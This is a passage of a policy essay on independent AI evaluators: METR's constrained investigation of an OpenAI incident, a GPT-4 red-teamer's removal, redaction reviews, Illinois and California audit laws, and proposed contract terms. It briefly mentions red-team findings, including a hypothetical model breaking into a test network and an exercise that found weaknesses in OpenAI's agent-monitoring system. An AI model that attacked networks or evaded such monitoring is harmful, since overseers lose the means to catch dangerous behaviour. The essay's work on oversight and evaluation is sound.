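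According to the published report, the agreed period was 18 days, not a single week, though virtually every transcript the investigators read came from the last seven days. Some online critics made the same mistake about the dates. It is understandable, because Greenblatt (2026) himself called 7–13 July the period OpenAI had defined, in a summary posted under the same title the day after the report. "Dictated" is also a little strong, since METR agreed to the questions and could have refused them, but OpenAI did set the dates and was the only one that held the evidence.

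Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he objected that the investigators couldn't query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted "many important details" about it. The report confirms that the investigators couldn't query the model and that OpenAI removed context about the model's training and use. It doesn't confirm that OpenAI hid many details that would have changed the conclusions.

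Other critics argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI had broad editorial control and could decline to invite METR again. The terms support a narrower criticism, since they let OpenAI redact non-public information and nothing in the report suggests that it could rewrite conclusions. But almost everything the investigators learned was non-public, so OpenAI could redact most of what they might have wanted to say.

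Blumenthal asked for answers by 24 September, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. Its spokesperson Nate Evans responded to separate inquiries from Hawley and Senator Chris Van Hollen, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). He said OpenAI had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report on what happened and what it learned. His statement doesn't explain why the outside investigation had the limits it did.

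There is a better defence than the one Evans gave. In July METR had acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, might take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own inquiry was still under way, and widened that access when they showed they needed more. The resulting reports were more informative than the company's account alone would have been. Casar himself used them to argue that the incident was far larger than OpenAI had first suggested.

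The guarantee that METR could describe its terms was also very useful, because much of the criticism of the investigation's limits relies on facts that the investigators disclosed. If the agreement had required METR to keep the scope secret, readers might have assumed that six days at OpenAI had covered everything.

The objection remains that the company under investigation decided what the investigation was about. METR's point about speed justifies a narrow first report on the assumption that a fuller one will follow, but OpenAI had not committed to allowing one.

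### Nathan Labenz and the GPT-4 red team

The Hugging Face investigators kept OpenAI's goodwill, but Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 for the company in 2022, says he lost it because of the people he talked to. His account shows how a developer can end an evaluator's access immediately, without going to court or even alleging a breach of contract.

In August 2022 Labenz received early access to the model because his company, Waymark, was a customer whose feedback OpenAI valued. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI added him to its red team, a group that looks for harmful behaviour by trying to provoke it. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz says that the group had about 30 members, only half of them active, and that he worked unpaid for two months, 80 hours a week.

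He told OpenAI that he supported the release of GPT-4 because he expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. But he said that the company did not have the model under control and that, without progress on safety, the next generation might be too dangerous to release. He asked what conditions the model had to meet before launch, and what OpenAI would do if later models remained uncontrollable. By his account, staff thanked him for the feedback and told him they could not discuss either question.

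Labenz then discussed the problem with a few friends in AI safety research, who suggested that he approach OpenAI's board. The board member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Meanwhile, another red-teamer he had consulted told OpenAI about their conversation. OpenAI staff called him to a video meeting and said they were removing him from the red team because they had heard he was "talking to people outside of OpenAI". He says that when the board member looked into his concerns, staff told her he could not be trusted, and she wrote to him that she would handle the matter internally from then on.

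This account relies entirely on Labenz's word, including for what OpenAI said at the meeting and what the board member wrote afterwards. He published it in November 2023, more than a year after the events began and just after the board had dismissed Altman, when interest in tensions between them was at its height. He suggested that his experience helped explain the dismissal. The host who interviewed him on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, cautioned that this was somewhat at odds with reporting that safety had not been the cause. That doubt is about why the board dismissed Altman and doesn't weaken Labenz's description of his own removal.

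Even if Labenz's account is entirely accurate, OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for ending his access. He had described the abilities of an unreleased model to friends outside the company. A developer can reasonably end a tester's access for this, whatever the tester's motives, and the reason Labenz quotes is consistent with it. His account therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI punished him for going to the board. He had also recommended the release, so this is not quite a case of an evaluator being overruled.

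The episode does show a weakness in relying on the board to hear outsiders' concerns. The board member didn't know Labenz and had little direct experience of the model, so she asked the staff whose work he was criticising. That let them respond to his complaint and also tell her whether to believe him. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said he received a warning after sending his memo to directors, at least had colleagues who knew his work. A volunteer the company has just removed has no standing there and can't run another test to support his case.

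After his removal, Labenz considered going to a major news organisation or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. Some weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model. This reassured him, because he took it as a sign that the company was trying out its safety controls carefully. He kept testing GPT-4 after it was released. One of his original prompts, which asked the model to write messages that trick people into giving away information, worked on every version until November 2023.

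He kept quiet about this partly to avoid helping criminals, and partly because he "worried about damaging my relationship with OpenAI". He had already lost his place as a tester, but his company still built on OpenAI's models, so he still had something to lose by criticising OpenAI. By then he was testing a public product, and his concern about the relationship had nothing to do with revealing secrets from the red team.

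### Staying quiet to keep access

Unlike him, METR doesn't depend on developers for money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models and internal records. That access depends on "strong working relationships with companies", a phrase the Hugging Face investigators used when they admitted that the fear of deterring future invitations had affected their report.

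An evaluator who cares only about safety can still have a strong reason to stay quiet. Suppose Ben's organisation expects to evaluate ten more models for the developer that overruled him, and each evaluation has a 5 per cent chance of getting a serious danger fixed. Ben could now criticise the release using only public facts, which his NDA allows. He thinks that this would add 40 percentage points to the chance that the developer never invites his organisation again. The expected cost is

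0.40 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.2 serious dangers left unfixed

On these invented figures, criticism is worthwhile only if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of getting the present danger fixed. The executives have already heard Ben's evidence and rejected it, so he might put the chance at 10 per cent and say nothing.

The problem is that the same reasoning will apply next time. When the developer overrules Ben on its next model, he will again have years of future evaluations to protect. His organisation could keep its access for a decade on the grounds that it might one day need to speak out, and never find an occasion that justified losing that access.

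Ben's figures also leave out a benefit of speaking out. A developer that knows its evaluator will publicly criticise a reckless release has more reason to fix problems before the evaluator raises them. If a reputation for bluntness made each future evaluation more valuable, some of the access Ben was protecting by staying silent would be worth less than he thought. But he can build that reputation only by risking his access at least once, and the developer might replace him with a gentler evaluator.

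The size of the risk depends on the evaluator. METR kept its access to OpenAI after the Hugging Face report. In October 2026 it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses. They had more than three times as long as the Hugging Face investigators had spent on site. In between, METR's president, Chris Painter, had given written testimony to the US Senate about the incident. Anthropic also kept working with METR, which evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and reviewed parts of the company's August risk report.

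This record suggests that a well-known evaluator can publish embarrassing findings and keep its access. It is weaker evidence about an evaluator in Ben's position. OpenAI would have lost a good deal of credibility if it had dropped METR in September, when members of Congress were asking about METR's access. If a developer quietly stopped inviting a small organisation after a confidential disagreement, nobody outside would notice, and the organisation's NDA might prevent it from explaining why.

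### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers made new promises of access in September 2026. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR also announced an inquiry into incidents involving Anthropic's agents and promised to publish the terms of its access.

If METR publishes those terms early, readers can compare them with the questions the final report answers. They could see, for example, whether Anthropic had excluded causes in training from the inquiry at the outset or the investigators had run out of time. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report from the inquiry, but it also omitted the Hugging Face report, so the list is weak evidence that METR has published nothing on Anthropic.

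Evaluators who work inside a company for months are more likely to find out what they don't know. The Hugging Face investigators needed three visits to establish which transcripts were missing, whereas someone permanently on site could have asked about them the same week. If Ben were embedded in the company, he might also hear of Ana's test, unless he worked under limits like those Zvi Mowshowitz criticised in OpenAI's November 2026 agreements.

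Working inside the company doesn't give Ben the right to publish. It may even limit what he can safely say, because the more secrets he learns, the harder it is to show that an opinion rests only on public facts.

Embedding can also increase an evaluator's dependence on a single company. The danger would be greatest if developers adopted a rule, under discussion in October, barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. METR can risk a dispute with OpenAI partly because it also works with Anthropic, so its researchers would still have frontier models to study if OpenAI stopped inviting them. An evaluator limited to one laboratory would lose all her inside access if that laboratory asked her to leave, and a rival might hesitate to admit someone who had just left after a dispute.

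## Terms that would let evaluators report over a developer's objection

Evaluators can ask for better terms before they sign an NDA. Six changes would help someone like Ben, the hypothetical evaluator whose team saw a model break into a test network in eight of twenty attempts before the executives released the model anyway. The table lists the changes roughly from easiest to hardest for a developer to accept.

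| Term | Routes it helps to open | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Review limited to trade secrets and security | The public | Control over criticism and tone |
| A deadline after which silence counts as consent | The public | The power to delay |
| A right to state conclusions without the evidence | All five, for opinions only | The power to keep a disagreement secret |
| A public statement about redactions | The public | The power to hide how much a redaction matters |
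| A carve-out for confidential reports | The board and a regulator; an expert body if the contract names one | Control over who examines the evidence |
| Access that the developer can't withdraw because of a finding | None directly, but it makes every route less costly to use | The power to replace a critical evaluator |

### Limiting the developer's review

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that reviewers would look only for confidential information. It had a similar one with Anthropic, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). If a contract limited review to trade secrets and security, an evaluator could publish a report despite a communications chief's objection to its tone, without breaking the NDA.

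The contract would have to define both terms. On security, according to the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold selected details. These include test data on weapons or hacking and methods of getting around safeguards. Ben could then publish his success rate but not the commands the model used.

Trade secrets are harder to define. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes four passages that Anthropic removed from a document to protect its intellectual property. METR found that one contained no intellectual property, though it agreed that the passage was commercially sensitive. Calling the passage intellectual property did little harm there, but if Ben's contract let the developer remove anything commercially sensitive, its reviewers could remove his success rate because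 it would alarm customers. The contract could prevent this by stating that results about dangerous abilities are not trade secrets, or by letting a neutral expert settle disputes within a few days.

A review deadline would stop a developer from blocking a report by never answering. Reviewers can work quickly, as OpenAI's did with METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But a developer can still refuse on the last day, and lawyers in a hurry may cut anything they have doubts about.

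The deadline can also come too late. Suppose Ben receives the final model six days before its release, needs four days to test it, and must then give the developer five working days to object. He can't publish until at least three days after the release. To prevent this, the contract would also have to set how early the developer must hand over the final model.

### Stating a conclusion without the evidence

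A right to state conclusions would stop developers from blocking evaluators' judgements about risk, as OpenAI had the power to do with METR's. Ben could tell anyone that the model exceeds the developer's published threshold for attacks on networks and that the safeguards are not ready, as long as he left out the eight break-ins.

Developers can fairly object to this term because, if Ben is wrong, the company may lose customers and may be unable to rebut him without revealing secrets. Letting the company print a reply beside his conclusion would partly address this. Readers would still have only Ben's word against the company's, but they would know that an evaluator with inside access had disagreed, and other researchers could test the released model to see who was right.

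A conclusion can also reveal some of the evidence behind it. If an evaluator announces that a model exceeds a threshold for hacking, competitors learn roughly what the model can do. The developer and evaluator could reduce disputes over such disclosures by agreeing in advance on a few standard verdicts, such as "below the threshold", "above the threshold" and "not enough information to judge".

### Public statements about redactions

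In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR has told readers how much the redactions matter. Anthropic argues in these reports that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, and it redacts some passages before publication. It gave METR the full text and, for the first review, asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions.

METR used four criteria:

1. Scope: how much Anthropic removed, and what kind of information it was.
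2. Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
3. Balance: whether the redactions were reasonable given both Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
4. Materiality: whether any redaction bore on METR's substantive disagreements with Anthropic's claims.

In the 2025 review, METR found the redactions relatively small and justified, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the missing information about how much its models had improved. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing power behind Claude Opus 4, adjusted for better algorithms, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold this information but considered it the only redacted material that mattered to its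 assessment, so readers know which part of the argument they have to take on trust.

In the 2026 review, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR assessed five redactions. It thought publishing any of the passages in full would disadvantage Anthropic without helping the public understand the risk much better, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them. It also suggested a more accurate label for a redaction that Anthropic had attributed to "public safety reasons".

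Anthropic also had a right to review METR's text. METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training, and disclosed the change. It published separate reviews of Anthropic's February draft and March revision. METR recommends reading its review of the February draft, which includes criticisms that Anthropic's revisions resolved. METR (2026) again published two versions when it reviewed part of Anthropic's next risk report in May.

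These terms had a serious weakness, because they let Anthropic veto publication of the entire Opus 4.6 review. METR wants future agreements to replace that veto with a right to make redactions only. However, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the document, so outsiders could have noticed if a veto had kept the promised review from appearing. Ben would benefit from the same permission, because a developer that blocked his report could not hide that he had evaluated the model.

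A statement about redactions also covers only what a developer removes from a document. Anthropic gave METR other information in private correspondence, and METR did not assess whether that information should have been public. A developer that expects an evaluator to judge its redactions could leave awkward facts out of the first draft.

### Confidential reports and secure access

An exception for confidential reports would let Ben bypass the executives without revealing his evidence to competitors or attackers. The contract should name who can receive these reports, so that he doesn't have to argue about who counts as a proper authority. It should also let him answer the directors' questions directly. Nathan Labenz says he lost that chance when an OpenAI board member relied on the staff he was criticising.

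Sending secrets to a regulator exposes a developer to investigation and perhaps to leaks. Outsiders could also request the documents under public-records laws, but legislators can prevent this. Illinois exempted specified information connected with its new AI safety law from disclosure, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The reporting carve-out could still achieve nothing if the directors side with the executives and the regulator finds no violation of the law.

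Security of access is the most demanding term because the developer would lose its power to end access without explanation. A developer must still be able to remove an evaluator who leaks secrets or attacks its systems. The contract could therefore require a developer that ends access soon after a critical finding to prove that it had a reason other than the finding. California's SB 53 puts a similar burden on employers who dismiss a whistleblower.

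If the contract promised only access, a developer could comply by giving Ben two days with the next model instead of two weeks. The contract would need to guarantee a minimum, such as ten working days with every major model for three years, and specify a remedy. An evaluator such as METR, which takes no payment for evaluations, would struggle to show that it had lost money when a developer ended its access, so a court might award it very little. An order to restore access, or a duty to publish the reason for ending it, would be more useful.

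An evaluator that is alone in asking for these terms may lose the work to one that doesn't ask. Evaluators could avoid this by agreeing on common conditions. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced the public launch of a network of independent evaluation organisations, along with a new standard for independent evaluations. METR helped launch the forum. Such a standard binds a developer only if the developer accepts it in a contract, but it would let an evaluator present a demand as normal practice rather than a sign of distrust.

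### Safe harbours for independent testers

Many testers have no contract with a developer beyond the terms every customer accepts. They test the public product, and the developer can suspend their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its usage rules. Longpre and colleagues (2024) complain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers often claim to support independent research without making clear which tests they allow.

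They give the example of Midjourney, which makes an image generator. After an artist tested the generator and found that it had a "visual plagiarism problem", the company updated its terms to make such research punishable by account suspension or legal action. In the terms, Midjourney warned users that if their infringement of intellectual property cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

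A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test its products in good faith. Once the model was on the market, Ben could repeat his test as an ordinary customer, and the promise would prevent the developer from closing his account merely because he had asked the model to attack a network he owned.

The safe harbour would not free the evaluator to publish what he learned under the NDA. It protects testing, while the NDA separately restricts what he may do with secrets the developer gave him. If he published the eight break-ins from the pre-release test, the developer could sue over the disclosure without objecting to the test. He might also have trouble using the safe harbour for a new test if he had used confidential information to design it. An evaluator who had never signed an NDA could run the same test and publish freely, but only after the release.

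### What mandatory audits change

Illinois's SB 315 will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The developer hires the auditor, so it normally chooses and pays the auditor too. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework, and must explain every failure it finds.

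The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Lawyers' descriptions differ on which version the state receives. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) specifies the full report, while Levi and colleagues' wording could mean the redacted copy. If the state gets only the redacted copy, the developer could remove evidence officials would need to judge a dispute.

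In either case, executives can't lawfully withhold the report from the state just because they disagree with it. Failing to send it can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

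However, the report reaches the state through the developer. Neither legal summary mentions a right for the auditor to report directly to the state against the client's wishes, so an auditor whose client withheld a report might still need a carve-out in its contract. Illinois protects covered employees who disclose violations and, according to LegiScan, also amended its general whistleblower statute to forbid retaliation for good-faith disclosures. Those protections might help an individual auditor whose employer punished them, but they wouldn't clearly release an auditing firm from its NDA.

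The audit also comes too late to stop most releases. If an auditor finishes its work every March and the developer breaks its framework by releasing a model in April, the state might not receive the finding until the following April. A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before it releases a model, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The summary might show that Ben's organisation had tested the model, but not necessarily that it had objected.

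TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that Illinois would make private companies reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. This concern is reasonable when a framework is vague. An auditor could easily check whether a developer had run a promised test, but would need much more judgement to decide whether Ben's test network was strong enough to count.

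California took a different approach in September 2026, when it adopted two laws on AI audits. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". The laws regulate who may conduct an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), but they don't require developers to have one.

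Starting in January 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors who check compliance with state AI law to register. They may not take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. An auditor also can't assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the client company within the previous 12 months. Under such a rule, Joe Benton, who managed a team on Anthropic's safety staff until September 2026, could not have audited that team's work for a year after leaving.

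SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of auditors with state credentials. A developer can use an audit to help reduce its legal liability for harm, so it has a reason to pay for one, but also to look for a lenient auditor. Mondaq describes no duty to send these audits to the state and no right for the auditor to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered officials to move some of the deadlines up by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing state-approved auditors inside frontier AI companies.

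California requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and Illinois requires developers to keep audit reports for the life of the model plus five years. If a model later causes harm, a court or investigator could learn from these records that an auditor had warned the developer, even if the auditor's contract barred it from saying so publicly.

Another proposal, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, would have frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments. An evaluator could then criticise one company without losing that company's fees. It could still lose access to the company's models, so that access would also need protection.

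### A specimen carve-out

The following clause is an illustration, not wording from a real contract or legal advice. It combines several of the terms above.

> If the evaluator concludes that a model exceeds a danger threshold the developer has published, it may report this in confidence to the developer's board and to the attorney general of the state where the developer has its headquarters. The evaluator must first tell the developer's management and allow five working days for an answer. It need not wait if the developer plans to release the model sooner. The report may include any information the recipients need to judge the conclusion, except model weights and working instructions for an attack. If the developer releases the model before the evaluator withdraws its conclusion, the evaluator may state publicly that it disagrees and which threshold is in dispute, but it may not publish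 the confidential evidence. The developer may not end, refuse or reduce access because of a report or statement that follows these terms. If it ends, refuses or reduces access within a year of the report or statement, it must prove that it had another reason.

Suppose Ben's organisation sends its finding to the executives on a Monday. They reply on Wednesday that the test network was weaker than a real one. The following Monday, his organisation sends the board and the attorney general the eight-in-twenty result and a description of the network's defences. The directors could ask Ben to repeat the test on a stronger network, which his original agreement didn't cover.

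If the directors do nothing and the company releases the model, his organisation can announce that it considers the model above the published threshold for attacks on networks, though it still can't reveal the success rate. Journalists and legislators would then know what to ask about, and Ana, the developer's own safety researcher, would learn that someone outside the company agreed with her.

The clause gives rights only to Ben's organisation, so he could do nothing under it if his manager decided not to press the matter. The parties could let individual staff make confidential reports too, though the organisation might then have to defend reports it disagreed with. The clause also depends on a published threshold. A developer could weaken the clause by replacing "can break into a well-defended network" with a phrase such as "poses unacceptable cyber risk". Ben's conclusion would then be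 much harder to defend.

### Whether developers would share less

The best argument against all of these terms is that developers may respond by showing evaluators less. Outside access is still mostly voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate". A developer that fears a report to the attorney general could offer a short test through an API and answer no questions, which would leave Ben unable to find the dangers that the terms would let him report.

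A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

share of dangers fixed = share the evaluator finds × share of those the developer fixes

Suppose that under an ordinary NDA an evaluator finds 60 per cent of serious dangers, and the developer fixes half of those. That gets 30 per cent of all serious dangers fixed. With the carve-out, the developer might fix 80 per cent of the dangers the evaluator finds, because it knows that the board or the attorney general could hear about the rest. If it also shares less, so that the evaluator finds only 45 per cent, the result is still better:

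0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36

If the evaluator finds only 35 per cent, the result is slightly worse than under the ordinary NDA:

0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28

On these invented figures, the carve-out is worthwhile if the evaluator still finds at least 37.5 per cent of serious dangers. Nobody has measured the real figures, and they probably differ between developers.

A developer's reason for withholding information affects whether these terms would lead it to share less with evaluators. A developer worried about competitors has little reason to share less if evaluators can report only to its own board in confidence, and only somewhat more if they can report to a regulator that can keep secrets. The reason is much stronger for a developer worried about embarrassment or lawsuits, and outsiders would most want to hear from the evaluators who work with such a developer.

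Anthropic's treatment of METR is mildly encouraging, since the company shared unredacted text with a reviewer who was free to criticise its redactions. But Anthropic kept a veto over the Opus 4.6 review, so this doesn't show what it would have shared without that veto.

The history of the Illinois law is more useful evidence of what developers will tolerate. CBS News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 throughout the process, although it requires audits whose results go to the state. Legislators had added rules to protect proprietary information, which presumably made support easier. The law also applies to every developer above the revenue threshold, so they all take the same risk, whereas a company that accepts a strict contract on its own takes a risk that its rivals can avoid.

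A developer that is legally required to have an audit may still not volunteer anything extra. Evaluators can partly protect themselves by listing in the contract the information they will receive, such as the final model, its raw reasoning and records of serious incidents. If the developer refuses to provide an item, the evaluator could be free to tell the public which one was missing.
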